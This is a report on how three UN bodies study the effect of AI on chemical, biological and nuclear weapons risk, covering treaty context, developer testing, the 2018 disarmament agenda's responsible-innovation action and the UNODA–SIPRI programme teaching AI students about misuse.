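# UNIDIR, UNODA and UNICRI research on AI and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk

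## The three UN bodies and the weapons risks they study

Three United Nations bodies study how artificial intelligence could change the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They are the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in New York, and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) in Turin. Much of what they publish on AI concerns military use, cyberattacks or propaganda, and only part of it deals with CBRN weapons. That part covers risks as different as a terrorist using a chatbot and a false alarm in a nuclear command post.

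### A research institute, a Secretariat office and a crime institute

The UN set up UNIDIR in October 1980 as a stopgap inside its training institute, UNITAR. The General Assembly made it autonomous in 1982, according to a United Nations (1984) budget paper. The budget proposed for 1985 provided for only a director, an assistant director and two support posts. Today the Secretary-General appoints the director, who reports to the General Assembly every year, and a board made up largely of diplomats and academics oversees the work, according to UNIDIR. Voluntary contributions pay for nearly all of it. In the UN General Assembly resolution *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), member states stressed the institute's value as a "stand-alone, autonomous institution". In practice, this means that diplomats do not negotiate the wording of UNIDIR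 papers, as they do with resolutions, and the authors can say what they think.

UNODA has less of that freedom. It is part of the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and so answers to the Secretary-General. Its mandate comes from resolutions that states have passed, which makes it awkward for UNODA to criticise those states. UNODA traces its origin to 1982, when a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament recommended such an office. It was later a centre within the Department of Political Affairs, became a department again in 1998, and took its present name in 2007. Its staff mostly support the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and provide impartial information to governments and the public.

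UNICRI is the oldest of the three and belongs to a different part of the UN. UNICRI's *Who We Are* traces its creation in 1968 to a 1965 resolution of the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN body for economic and social questions, that called for more UN work on preventing crime. Its board reports to ECOSOC through the UN's Crime Commission, according to UNICRI's *Governing Body*. The institute does research and also trains police, prosecutors and judges. It deals with CBRN weapons as things that criminals might smuggle or terrorists might use. In July 2026, for example, UNICRI reported on a tabletop exercise in Ukraine about investigating and prosecuting CBRN crimes.

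None of the three bodies can bind a state or a company. UNODA's staff support meetings where states may take on obligations, but the states decide whether to do so. Companies are not parties to disarmament treaties, and a treaty applies to them only when a government turns it into national law.

### The treaties they work around

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological and toxin weapons. It had 189 parties in September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…* (2025). The convention has no verification body. Its four-person support unit, which UNODA houses in Geneva, does administrative work. It prepares meetings and collects the yearly reports in which states describe their own laboratories,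 vaccine plants and disease outbreaks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to check that states comply. By August 2025, states had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared, and the OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections of industrial sites, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use…* (2025). That tonnage excludes any weapons states did not declare. The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and it documented chemical attacks in Syria after the country had joined the convention.

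The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. Safeguards inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those other states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. The IAEA has no similar power to check whether the five nuclear-weapon states are keeping their promise to pursue disarmament.

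Two of the treaties have inspectors, but the one on biological weapons, the field where people worry most about AI, does not. One reason is that it is hard to say what an inspector should look for. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons. Biology is the standard case of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that serves a peaceful purpose and can also be used for a weapon.

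Since 2023 a working group of the convention's parties has been negotiating over this and over a standing mechanism to review new science. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. By the end of the August session, the support unit had marked 93.5 per cent of the draft text green or yellow (green means agreed). But Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for two decades, warned in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that if the group fails, it is hard to see what the 2027 conference could produce. The outcome matters for research on AI and biology because a science mechanism would give the convention a regular place to consider it.

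Inspectors would not resolve the risks from AI in any case, because they count physical things, such as drums of a listed chemical or kilograms of uranium. A trained AI model is a computer file that anyone can copy.

### How AI could add to the risk

Natasha Bajema and Mara Zarka (2025) argue in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, that discussions of "the impact of AI" on weapons tend to go wrong because they lump together tools that have little in common. They ask policymakers to name the tool, the data behind it and the task. They also separate generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which learns from vast amounts of internet text and has general abilities, from predictive AI, which learns from curated data to do one defined job. Each type raises its own concern, and a third concern, about AI in nuclear command, involves weapons that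 already exist.

Making a weapon of mass destruction takes knowledge that is scattered over many publications written for specialists. A chatbot can gather this knowledge, explain it at the reader's level and answer follow-up questions when something does not work. The fear is that people who would once have given up will now get further. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads, so it exists even when the chatbot works properly and its answers are correct.

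How much this matters depends on whether a lack of knowledge was what held people back. Bajema and Zarka think it was only one of the obstacles. Someone who has the right materials must still weaponise and deliver them, and many of the hurdles to doing so remain. They also argue that greater capability does not by itself lead to use, because somebody has to want the weapon and judge AI a sensible way to get it. They conclude that AI "does not yet constitute a revolution". By their account, it offers nuclear programmes efficiency more than access, and chemical programmes incremental gains. In biology, it brings new efficiencies, but the existing hurdles remain.

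That verdict rests on expert opinion. An agency of the US Department of Defense funded the year-long project, which began with a literature review and interviews, followed by a survey of nuclear, biological and chemical specialists and a workshop to sketch scenarios for the next five to ten years. Bajema and Zarka favoured experts who advise governments because there are few historical cases to learn from. That is a fair reason, but the result reflects what one professional community believed in 2025. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens any assumptions the experts made about how well a chatbot can explain difficult science, but has much less effect on their point about materials, facilities and delivery.

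The study also raises a complication. AI can help directly only where people have turned part of the work into data or where machines already do it. This shift is already well advanced in biology, where laboratories store the genomes of pathogens as digital files. Some technologies, such as 3D printers, drones and gene synthesis machines, also connect the digital and the physical. If AI makes these easier to use, it removes part of the physical barrier, even if no chatbot explains how to do the work.

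Specialised design tools pose a different risk from chatbots. A protein-design model proposes new proteins with a chosen property, and a drug-design model does the same for small molecules. These tools are meant for medicine, but they are dual-use because a model that helps chemists avoid toxic compounds has to contain information about toxicity, which someone could use to design toxic ones. They usually require training, and a novice would not know what to ask for or what to do with a list of candidate molecules. The concern is therefore someone already skilled, perhaps with a laboratory or a state's support, who might now make something that is on no control list. Safeguards designed for chatbots do little to prevent this, because the request can look like ordinary research.

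The danger of using AI in nuclear command and early warning is a bad decision made quickly, rather than a new weapon. Early-warning systems watch for incoming missiles, and command systems carry information up to leaders and orders down to the forces. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly set out the risks in a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, distort what leaders see and shorten the time they have to respond. The systems can also malfunction, be hacked or produce hallucinations, which are false outputs that look sound. Any of these could lead to an unintended or unauthorised launch. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI.

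The demand has no legal force, and the states it addresses did not support it. The United Nations reported a vote of 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, with France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voting against. Every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Yet the resolution quotes with approval France and Britain's policy of keeping human control over nuclear decisions, and a similar statement by China and the United States from November 2024. These governments seem to accept the principle but dislike having the General Assembly tell them how to apply it. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, early drafts referred to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final draft did not. The conference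 still closed without agreement, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

Wilfred Wan directs the programme on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that has worked with UNODA on AI. In *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, Wan calls AI in nuclear command systems an important topic but finds the growing entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces arguably more worrying. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine used conventional drones, which AI had probably helped to train, to attack part of Russia's nuclear force, damaging more than 40 strategic bombers. Wan argues that the response could have been far worse if Moscow had read the attack as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken that force. On this view, a rule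 that keeps a human in charge of the launch decision is not enough, because the human may be deciding in a crisis that AI-enabled conventional weapons helped to create.

### How developers test for weapons knowledge

Governments have inspectors for reactors and chemical plants but no comparable inspectors for AI models. The companies that build the models do most of the testing, especially the frontier developers, whose general-purpose models are the most capable.

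The least expensive test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. A biology benchmark might include questions about how to fix a failed experiment, with the model's answers compared with those of trained scientists. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so a developer can run one on every new model and track the trend. However, a high score shows only that the model contains relevant knowledge, not that a person using the model could apply it. Some developers therefore also run trials in which one group works on a task with a model and another works without one.

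Red-teaming comes closer to how a real adversary would behave. Experts or other AI systems try to get harmful output or behaviour from the model, for example by rewording a request it has refused. A successful attempt is solid evidence of a weakness, but a failure is harder to interpret because someone with more patience or a better idea might still succeed.

Most large developers have published a policy, called a safety framework, for deciding how to act on the test results. It lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what the company will do when a model has them. A typical entry is the ability to give serious help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. In response, the company might filter the model's answers, tighten security around its files or delay its release. The company usually writes the policy, runs the tests and judges the outcome itself. Design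 tools for proteins and molecules often come from university laboratories that have no such policy.

Information hazards also make these risks harder to study. A good benchmark of dangerous questions shows readers which questions are worth asking, and a detailed red-teaming report shows which methods get past a model's safeguards. Developers therefore withhold much of this material, and outsiders, including UN researchers, have to judge the risk from summaries. The UN bodies also have to limit what they publish about weapons, because anyone can read their reports.

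UNIDIR, UNODA and UNICRI exist primarily to serve governments, but most of the people who test AI models and decide whether to release them work in companies. We therefore need to find out who reads the three bodies' research on AI and CBRN weapons, what it recommends, and whether any of it reaches the developers.

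## The Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda and responsible science

UNODA's work with the people who build AI largely dates from May 2018, when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched a disarmament agenda. UNODA's *Securing Our Common Future* (2018), the text of the agenda, ranges from nuclear arsenals to badly guarded ammunition depots. Guterres called it a non-paper, which in UN usage means a document without formal status, and wrote in the foreword that he did not mean it to impose specific measures on states. Boxes headed "Action" set out what he or a named UN body will do.

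### The action on responsible innovation

In one of the agenda's boxes, Guterres undertakes to work with researchers, engineers and companies to promote responsible innovation. He wants "to ensure its application for peaceful purposes" and to see that people share knowledge responsibly, in line with the UN's principles and aims. The printed agenda does not number its actions, but the action on raising awareness of new weapon technologies is Action 24 in UNODA's *Report of the Secretary-General on current developments in science and technology* (2020), and counting on from there makes this one Action 28.

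"Ensure" is a strong word, since the Secretary-General has no authority over companies. Guterres also did not explain what he meant by responsible innovation. UNODA and SIPRI came to use the term to mean looking for the possible harms of research or a product, judging how serious they are, and reducing them while the work is still going on. For example, a university group that builds a model for designing drugs might ask, before publishing it, whether someone could use it to design nerve agents. If so, the group might leave the worst toxicity data out of the training set or share the model only with chemists it has vetted, decisions that treaty inspectors never see.

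Guterres assigned tasks to particular bodies in neighbouring boxes. For instance, UNODA was to help states compare how they review the legality of new weapons, and UNIDIR was to publish studies and bring states together with researchers and companies. For responsible innovation he named only himself, which in practice has meant UNODA. The United Nations publishes the implementation plan on a web page, *Securing our common future, An Agenda for Disarmament*, where governments and regional organisations can sign up as "champions" or "supporters" of an action and promise it political or financial help. The page has no such role for companies or universities, although Action 28 is about them.

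### Why Guterres turned to scientists and companies

Guterres started from the failures of governments. Multilateral disarmament negotiations had been deadlocked for more than two decades, and on some issues states were not talking at all. He also thought technology was developing too fast for national regulators.

Scientists had a record of helping disarmament efforts. In 1955 an appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein started a movement against nuclear weapons that included former members of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. Scientists later warned of nuclear winter, developed ways to check that states do not divert nuclear and chemical material to weapons, and investigated reported uses of banned weapons. By 2018, roboticists and entrepreneurs were speaking out against autonomous weapons, and several companies had declared that their technology should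 serve only peaceful purposes.

Guterres was asking for something a little different from what the Manhattan Project veterans did. They spoke out once the bomb existed, and mostly had to persuade people in governments. Engineers who practise responsible innovation have to change their own work in advance, often without knowing who will use it or for what.

Little of this concerned AI and CBRN weapons. In the agenda's chapter on new technologies, written more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, Guterres discussed AI mainly in connection with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. He thought synthetic biology and genome editing, rather than AI, might make prohibited weapons easier to obtain, and he worried that 3D printing could help controlled items spread undetected.

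Biologists already had some experience of this approach. In 2005 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention devoted their meetings to codes of conduct for scientists. They agreed that codes were useful but did not write a binding one. The best-known recent example is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, which came from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. The guidelines consist of ten principles that institutions can adapt into their own codes. Like Action 28, they are voluntary and call on people to think about misuse during the research and to take care over what they publish.

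A code for biologists is backed by a treaty ban on biological weapons that each party has to enforce domestically. A scientist who makes a biological weapon normally breaks the law, whether or not the laboratory has a code. An AI developer who releases a model that can provide dangerous information about pathogens has usually not violated that ban, because the developer did not intend to make a weapon. Preventing misuse therefore depends more on voluntary codes in AI than in biology.

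### The reports on science and technology

Guterres also promised to keep states informed about new weapon technologies. The General Assembly had asked him to do so in 2017, in a resolution led by India (Brehm, 2019). Maya Brehm wrote that paper, *Envisioning Sustainable Security*, for Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons and the law. Guterres's first report, published in July 2018, covered AI and autonomous systems, biology and chemistry, missiles, space, electromagnetic technologies and new materials. It concentrated on applications that armed forces could field within five years.

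Brehm objects to that horizon because states can do little to stop a weapon that is so close to use. Looking further ahead has not worked well either. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons refused to keep science and technology as a separate agenda item. One diplomat compared the problem to a "Catch-22" in which a development is always either too distant and uncertain to discuss or too close and specific.

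The General Assembly has kept asking for updates. In the 2020 edition (United Nations, 2020), Guterres first insisted that efforts to govern new weapon technologies should not hamper any state's growth or innovation, then warned of growing concerns about new technology. The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025) covers developments "of relevance to weapons, means or methods of warfare" and the forums where governments discuss them, as did the 2024 edition. This scope includes CBRN weapons along with every other kind, but it includes a drug-design model or a general chatbot only because someone might use it to help make weapons.

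At Guterres's request, his Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters looked ahead to 2045, the UN's hundredth anniversary. In its July 2025 report (United Nations, 2025), the board described looking for ways in which new technology intersects with existing weapons. Seven years after Action 28, it was also still looking for tools to close gaps in governance and make technological progress "responsible and accountable".

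### SIPRI's proposal

In November 2020, SIPRI published the first detailed attempt to apply the idea to AI. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards (2020) argue that responsible innovation could reduce the humanitarian and strategic risks of military AI and so help to achieve the aims of arms control. Many universities and companies already take part in responsible AI initiatives, and many have systems for complying with export controls. They advise arms control specialists to build on both to draw academics and companies into governing the risks.

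Under export control law, a company that wants to sell a listed item abroad, such as a fermenter that could grow pathogens, may need a licence and must find out who the buyer is and what the item is for. Its compliance staff are therefore used to asking how a customer might misuse a product. The SIPRI proposal has a stronger legal basis than Action 28 because part of it relies on these existing duties. It helps less when a developer puts a model online for anyone to download, because there is no customer to check and export laws generally exempt information that is already public.

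Boulanin and colleagues wrote about the military use of AI, which bears only indirectly on CBRN weapons. UNODA and SIPRI then turned to civilian AI. They had concluded from their earlier work that people in that field were too often unaware of how others could misuse the technology, according to UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, which describes the EU-funded teaching project that grew out of this work.

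### Voluntary responsibility or binding rules?

Brehm had objected to this approach in 2019, arguing that promoting responsible innovation cannot replace laws and political decisions. Few codes of ethics have anyone to enforce them, and an analysis Brehm cites found "a lot of virtue signalling going on" in AI guidelines. A company can use a code to deflect criticism without giving up any control over what it builds. Codes also tend to leave decisions to a small circle of experts who regard the technology as inevitable, so nobody asks whether it should exist. The dispute over Google's part in Project Maven, a US military AI programme, showed that engineers also disagree about what is ethical.

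Brehm was writing mainly about conventional weapons, and the point about disagreement is weaker for biological and chemical ones. Nearly every state has banned those, so engineers do not have to decide among themselves whether a nerve agent is acceptable, though they can still disagree about whether to publish a drug-design model. But the lack of enforcement matters more here than in most fields. If nineteen laboratories hold back a dangerous model and a twentieth releases a similar one, the nineteen have achieved very little. A national law would have the same gap if the twentieth laboratory were abroad, which is an argument for international rules rather than voluntary ones.

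Supporters of the voluntary approach reply that treaties move too slowly for software. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, made the case most fully when it proposed the teaching project in *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022). Algorithms and data are intangible and change quickly, so governments struggle to control their transfer. Private companies lead the research and want to protect their algorithms, while people with the skills to repurpose AI live all over the world. The service doubted that arms control could deal with these problems and presented responsible innovation as a "self-governance mechanism" for people who work in civilian AI. Its examples of misuse were deepfakes in disinformation campaigns and the recreational drones that Islamic State armed in Syria, neither of which involves CBRN weapons.

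Treaties are slow to negotiate, as the unfinished talks on checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention show. But their slowness is not evidence that voluntary measures work. A government can also make binding rules without waiting for other countries, by changing its licensing law or export control list.

Brehm also rejects the picture of a race between technology and law because it makes technology look like a force that nobody steers, when governments pay for military research and reward the companies that do it. UN members took a harder line in 1978, when they described the competition to refine weapons as an incalculable threat to peace, than Guterres did in 2018, when he wrote that the faster development of new weapon technologies was "not bad per se". Brehm adds that deliberation is slow for good reason, since states need time to argue over contested questions. These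 arguments apply better to missiles than to general-purpose AI, which private companies develop mostly for civilian customers. Governments did not set the pace of AI development as they do for an arms programme, and they have fewer ways to slow it.

UNODA could hardly have chosen binding rules, since only states can make them and the Secretary-General's staff can deliver only voluntary measures. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) bars the teaching project from creating new standards, principles or regulation, and from acting in areas that belong to member states. Guterres never offered voluntary responsibility as a replacement for law. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reported him as saying that governments must improve oversight, transparency and accountability to keep science and technology peaceful.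 His 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, called for new governance frameworks under the same heading as responsible innovation, according to CADE's *Digital technologies in UN Secretary-General’s Policy Brief*.

### What UNODA had done by 2026

Guterres set no target or deadline for Action 28 in the agenda, so no one can say what share of it UNODA has completed. The UN plan's web page has a column for the status of each action, but the UN last updated the page in 2021.

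In September 2021 UNODA held two online workshops for 40 young engineers and innovators from Vodafone, a telecoms company, and explicitly linked them to the agenda's promise, according to UNODA's *Young industry practitioners discuss how to innovate responsibly* (2021). The participants worked through scenarios and debated who is responsible when an autonomous system makes a mistake, what to do about biased training data, and what happens when general-use technology is put into weapons. Charles Ovink, the UNODA official in charge of this work, has also led activities with universities in New York, Paris, Tokyo and Singapore, among others. In 2025 he joined a panel with a speaker from Google DeepMind and two Korean professors, and on 13 October he met researchers at Princeton's programme on science and global security, according to UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly*.

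UNODA has therefore engaged with scientists, engineers and industry, as the first half of the action promised, but on a small scale, and Vodafone is not a frontier developer. None of the questions that UNODA reported from the Vodafone workshops was about CBRN weapons, and the 2025 panel dealt with human-robot interaction, bias, oversight and the risk of misuse. Attendance figures cannot show whether any engineer later built something differently.

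The reports to the General Assembly are easier to track. The UN keeps a separate record of progress on the Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in 2024, and the record's *Action 27(e)* page lists UNODA as responsible for preparing these reports. UNODA completed the 2025 report on time. In March 2026 the page listed the next one, due by 31 August, as "not started". UNODA meets the milestone by issuing the report, whether or not any state acts on it.

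The 2018 agenda is still in effect. In a recent budget document, the United Nations describes UNODA's work as "informed by" the agenda, but "guided by" the Sustainable Development Goals and reforms that the General Assembly has endorsed. But Action 28 is a personal commitment by Secretary-General Guterres, who leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor can keep, change or drop it.

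## The UNODA and SIPRI project to teach AI students and lecturers

Before 2022, UNODA had tested ways of teaching science and engineering students about the wider effects of their work, but only in small pilots. On 18 November 2022, the Council of the EU adopted Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269, agreeing to fund a full programme called "Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security". The money came through the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP), not as a research grant.

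The Council of the European Union set the budget at €1,782,285.71 and the term at 36 months from the signing of the funding agreement. UNODA ran the project with SIPRI's support, and the two had to report jointly every quarter. The project was meant to get people who work on civilian AI to do more about the risk that "irresponsible actors" divert or misuse it.

The European External Action Service, which drafted the proposal, planned to reach people who teach AI, their students, and industry. It called students central to any effective effort. Teaching students is a slow way to reach developers, because a doctoral student who attended a workshop in 2023 may need years to get a job helping decide whether to release a model. But students also publish their own papers and code, which the teaching could influence within months.

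Little in the project's design concerned CBRN weapons. The decision's preamble cites the EU's strategy against illicit small arms and does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. UNODA recruited an advisory board of six AI experts, who could comment on the project but not make decisions. Raja Chatila, Edson Prestes and Ludovic Righetti are roboticists, Frank Dignum studies software agents that imitate social behaviour, and Julia Stoyanovich works on responsible data science. Abhishek Gupta, who died during the project, advised companies on responsible AI. None of the six official biographies mentions work on CBRN weapons.

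### The programme of events

In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) list 24 events they organised between 2022 and 2025. They thank more than 200 experts from universities, companies, governments and international organisations for sharing their views. The table shows the events alongside the numbers in the 2022 proposal.

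| Event | Held | Planned | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistakeholder dialogues | 7 | Up to 7 | Experts from universities, companies, civil society and government |
| Public panels | 2 | 2 | Anyone interested |
| Closed private-sector roundtables | 6 | Up to 6 | AI companies |
| Student workshops | 5 | 5 | Master's and doctoral students |
| Faculty roundtables | 4 | None listed separately | Professors and lecturers |

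The project matched the planned numbers almost exactly, but not the planned locations. The proposal paired a university in the EU with one elsewhere for each of four regional workshops, so that the series would cover Latin America and the Caribbean, North America, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific. UNODA and SIPRI held the first four workshops with local universities in Malmö, Tallinn, Lisbon and Brussels, and brought students in from other continents. The fifth seems to have been a two-day meeting in New York in May 2025, where students joined researchers and lecturers at New York University and UN headquarters. Because the workshops were in Europe and the United States, many of the students the project most wanted to reach needed a visa.

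At least one public event came close to the subject of biological weapons. In May 2024 UNODA and SIPRI held a panel on what AI developers could learn from the biotech industry about preventing misuse. The proposal had also asked for lessons from the biological and chemical industries, which have faced dual-use problems for much longer than software companies.

### What students did in Lisbon

The third workshop took place on 6 and 7 June 2024 with the help of Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon. It had 18 participants, eight women and ten men, from 11 countries including Brazil, China, India, Syria and Viet Nam, according to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025). The workshop in Malmö had 24 participants and the one in Tallinn had 18, so the first three workshops had 60 in total. If the other two were of similar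 size, the project taught about 100 students in person.

Over the two days in Lisbon, the students discussed how other people might misuse civilian AI, what a researcher can do to prevent it and which international rules already apply. They wrote risk assessments and criticised one another's ideas. They also did a red- and blue-team exercise, a format from security testing. In a classroom version, the red team looks for harmful uses of a technology and the blue team looks for ways to prevent those uses. In Tallinn, the organisers built the exercise around a scenario and polled the class during it.

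Negishi, who took part in the Malmö workshop, describes the teaching in more detail in *workshop responsible ai*. The students learned to think of a risk in terms of how likely the harm is and how large it would be. They then sorted AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks. An accident happens when someone uses a system properly and it still does harm, as when recruiting software treats one group unfairly. Misuse is deliberate, as with a deepfake of a politician. Structural risks come from the way AI changes society, for instance when a few corporations dominate the market. None of Negishi's examples involves a CBRN weapon.

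The class also compared ways of governing technology. According to Negishi's notes, binding law has a large effect but is hard to agree on and change, while self-regulation is easy to set up but has a small effect. The project taught this even though its funders had presented responsible innovation as a form of self-governance.

The organisers of the Brussels workshop chose students partly for their motivation and did not require any knowledge of ethics or international security. Two days can give such a group a vocabulary, which is useful because Boulanin and colleagues found that AI students often lacked the words and reference points to see how their work connected to peace and security. But two days is a short time to learn to judge a biological or chemical risk, and most of the students came from computing and engineering.

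### The 2025 handbook

UNODA and SIPRI turned what they had tried out in class into a book, the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, by Charles Ovink, Vincent Boulanin and Jules Palayer. UNODA published it in July 2025 as Occasional Paper No. 45. The handbook is for lecturers who want to add material to a course and for people reading on their own. It is meant to help AI practitioners understand, evaluate and reduce the risk of misuse while they are still doing the research.

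UNODA's *The governance of AI and international peace and security* (2025) covers how states and institutions govern AI in 18 pages (pp. 25–42). The next chapter, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), subtitled "a how-to guide", covers what to do in the laboratory in 21 pages (pp. 43–63). The five sets of teaching material in UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security* have a similar balance of governance and practice. They begin with AI and security, cover governance in two sets, and end with responsible AI and examples of standards, tools and practices.

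The handbook also defines responsible AI as AI that should be safe, secure, legal, ethical, trustworthy and socially desirable. Its authors reprinted this definition in their November 2025 report. Most of these qualities are familiar from AI ethics courses, which usually focus on systems that fail or discriminate. Misuse comes under "secure", which requires designers to protect a system against attack and against people who want to use it for harm.

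The method follows the usual steps of responsible innovation, which are to find possible harms, assess them and reduce them. Boulanin and colleagues also want a research team to consider benefits, and to judge both harms and benefits by their likelihood and scale. The team then uses the results to guide or limit the design, for example by adding a restriction to the product's requirements. The steps are the same for a drone, a chatbot and a protein-design model, and the method has no fixed list of forbidden outcomes.

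The method is general, so CBRN weapons risk is only one of the subjects it can cover. The handbook's stated objective covers the misuse of civilian AI of every kind. Neither the objective nor the titles of the five teaching sets name a weapon. A general method suits a class in which one student works on robots and another on medical images, but a team with no chemist may never think of a chemical risk at the first step. Boulanin and colleagues accept that the method is no "cure-all" and that a team looking at only one set of risks can miss the others. They say it needs the right tools and enough outside advice.

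### Working through the drug-discovery case

A 2022 study makes a good exercise for such a class. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that an AI tool for discovering drugs proposed toxic molecules when they used it to look for them, working entirely on a computer. A lecturer could put the class in the researchers' position just before publication and ask them to decide what to make public.

The red team starts by asking who would want the tool. A novice can do little with a list of molecules, so the more likely users are a trained chemist with a laboratory and one with government support. The red team should also write down what each would still lack, because otherwise it will tend to treat a molecule on a screen as a weapon.

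Both teams then evaluate the risk. They can easily agree on its scale, since a new chemical weapon could kill many people. Likelihood is much harder to agree on because there are no recorded past cases to count, and two sensible groups may give the same tool very different scores. A good lecturer would make them explain the difference. One group may have had the novice in mind and the other the state laboratory, in which case they have assessed different risks and should score each one separately.

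The blue team has to decide what to do. Boulanin and colleagues list several alternatives to publishing everything or nothing. Academics can ask peer reviewers about possible harm, consult the university's ethics staff, leave out sensitive details, release a version with reduced abilities, or check that their collaborators will keep sensitive parts to themselves. Urbina and colleagues explained the general logic of their experiment but left out some of the details another person would need to repeat it.

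That choice let them warn other scientists, and people in the field now cite the paper often. But other researchers cannot fully check a result without the details, and even the general logic shows readers that such a result is possible. The blue team should also ask whom the omission stops. A skilled chemist with a similar tool might work out the missing parts, while the people most likely to give up are those who could not have made the molecules anyway. Limiting the tool itself might therefore be more effective than limiting the paper, but a version without toxicity data would be worse at its proper job.

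The exercise has no single right answer, and a class might reasonably end up divided. Students can learn from it to have the argument before the paper and the code are online.

### What the project learned about universities

Boulanin and colleagues found that AI students rarely have this kind of discussion. Science and engineering degrees generally do not cover responsible innovation. Some lecturers would like to add it but cannot because a government ministry sets the curriculum or the course is already full. The faculty roundtables addressed this problem. At a two-hour session in Brussels in November 2024, professors and curriculum developers compared existing courses and looked for gaps, according to *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners* (2024) from FARI, an AI institute in Brussels.

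Much university research is theoretical, and doctoral students at the workshops said it took quite some imagination to see how anyone could misuse it. The risk of misuse is easier to judge in applied work. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of an algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones. A researcher who posts it on GitHub, a website for sharing code, makes it available to any army or armed group.

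Large universities often have a review board that can advise on misuse, export controls and ethics. Researchers usually have to approach the board themselves, and the professors the project consulted said that many researchers, especially junior ones, do not. Some skip the board even when they are required to consult it. A researcher who does not know that a drone algorithm may need an export licence is unlikely to ask about one, so boards that wait for questions depend on the training that the degrees leave out.

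Career incentives are a harder problem than researchers' ignorance of the risks. Universities promote people for publications, so young researchers who spend a month assessing how a paper could be misused, or who hold back part of it, gain nothing when they apply for their next job. They may also lose out if a rival publishes first. The pressure to publish also discourages them from talking to lawyers and social scientists, who might notice a risk that an engineer would miss.

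These findings come from conversations, not a survey. Boulanin and colleagues say that mapping practice at universities worldwide would hardly be feasible, and they present what they heard as high-level observations. People who attend a two-day workshop on responsible AI probably care more about the subject than their colleagues. If even they found the teaching and incentives poor, the average department is unlikely to be doing better. The claim about review boards is weaker because it rests on what professors said about other people and includes no figures.

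Nearly everyone seemed to accept that researchers should think about the effects of their work, but they disagreed about how far this should influence what researchers publish. In the summary of their recommendations, Boulanin and colleagues ask senior academics to set an example, support responsible innovation in AI courses, let students discuss it in technical classes and peer review, and encourage work across disciplines. A determined professor could do all of this next term, but it wouldn't change what promotion committees count, which Boulanin and colleagues themselves consider a large part of the problem.

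### Whether the teaching changed anything

The European External Action Service promised in the proposal to run surveys before and after the activities to demonstrate their short- and long-term value. UNODA's public accounts of the student workshops give dates, attendance and nationalities but no survey results. A survey at the end of a two-day workshop could show only what students had learned or intended to do. Finding out whether they behaved differently would require asking them a year or two later whether they had consulted a review board, changed a design or held back a detail.

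Negishi's write-up is a small piece of evidence that the teaching was clear enough for a participant to explain it to others. But the write-up is unfinished, and its sections on responsible innovation and possible scenarios have headings but no text.

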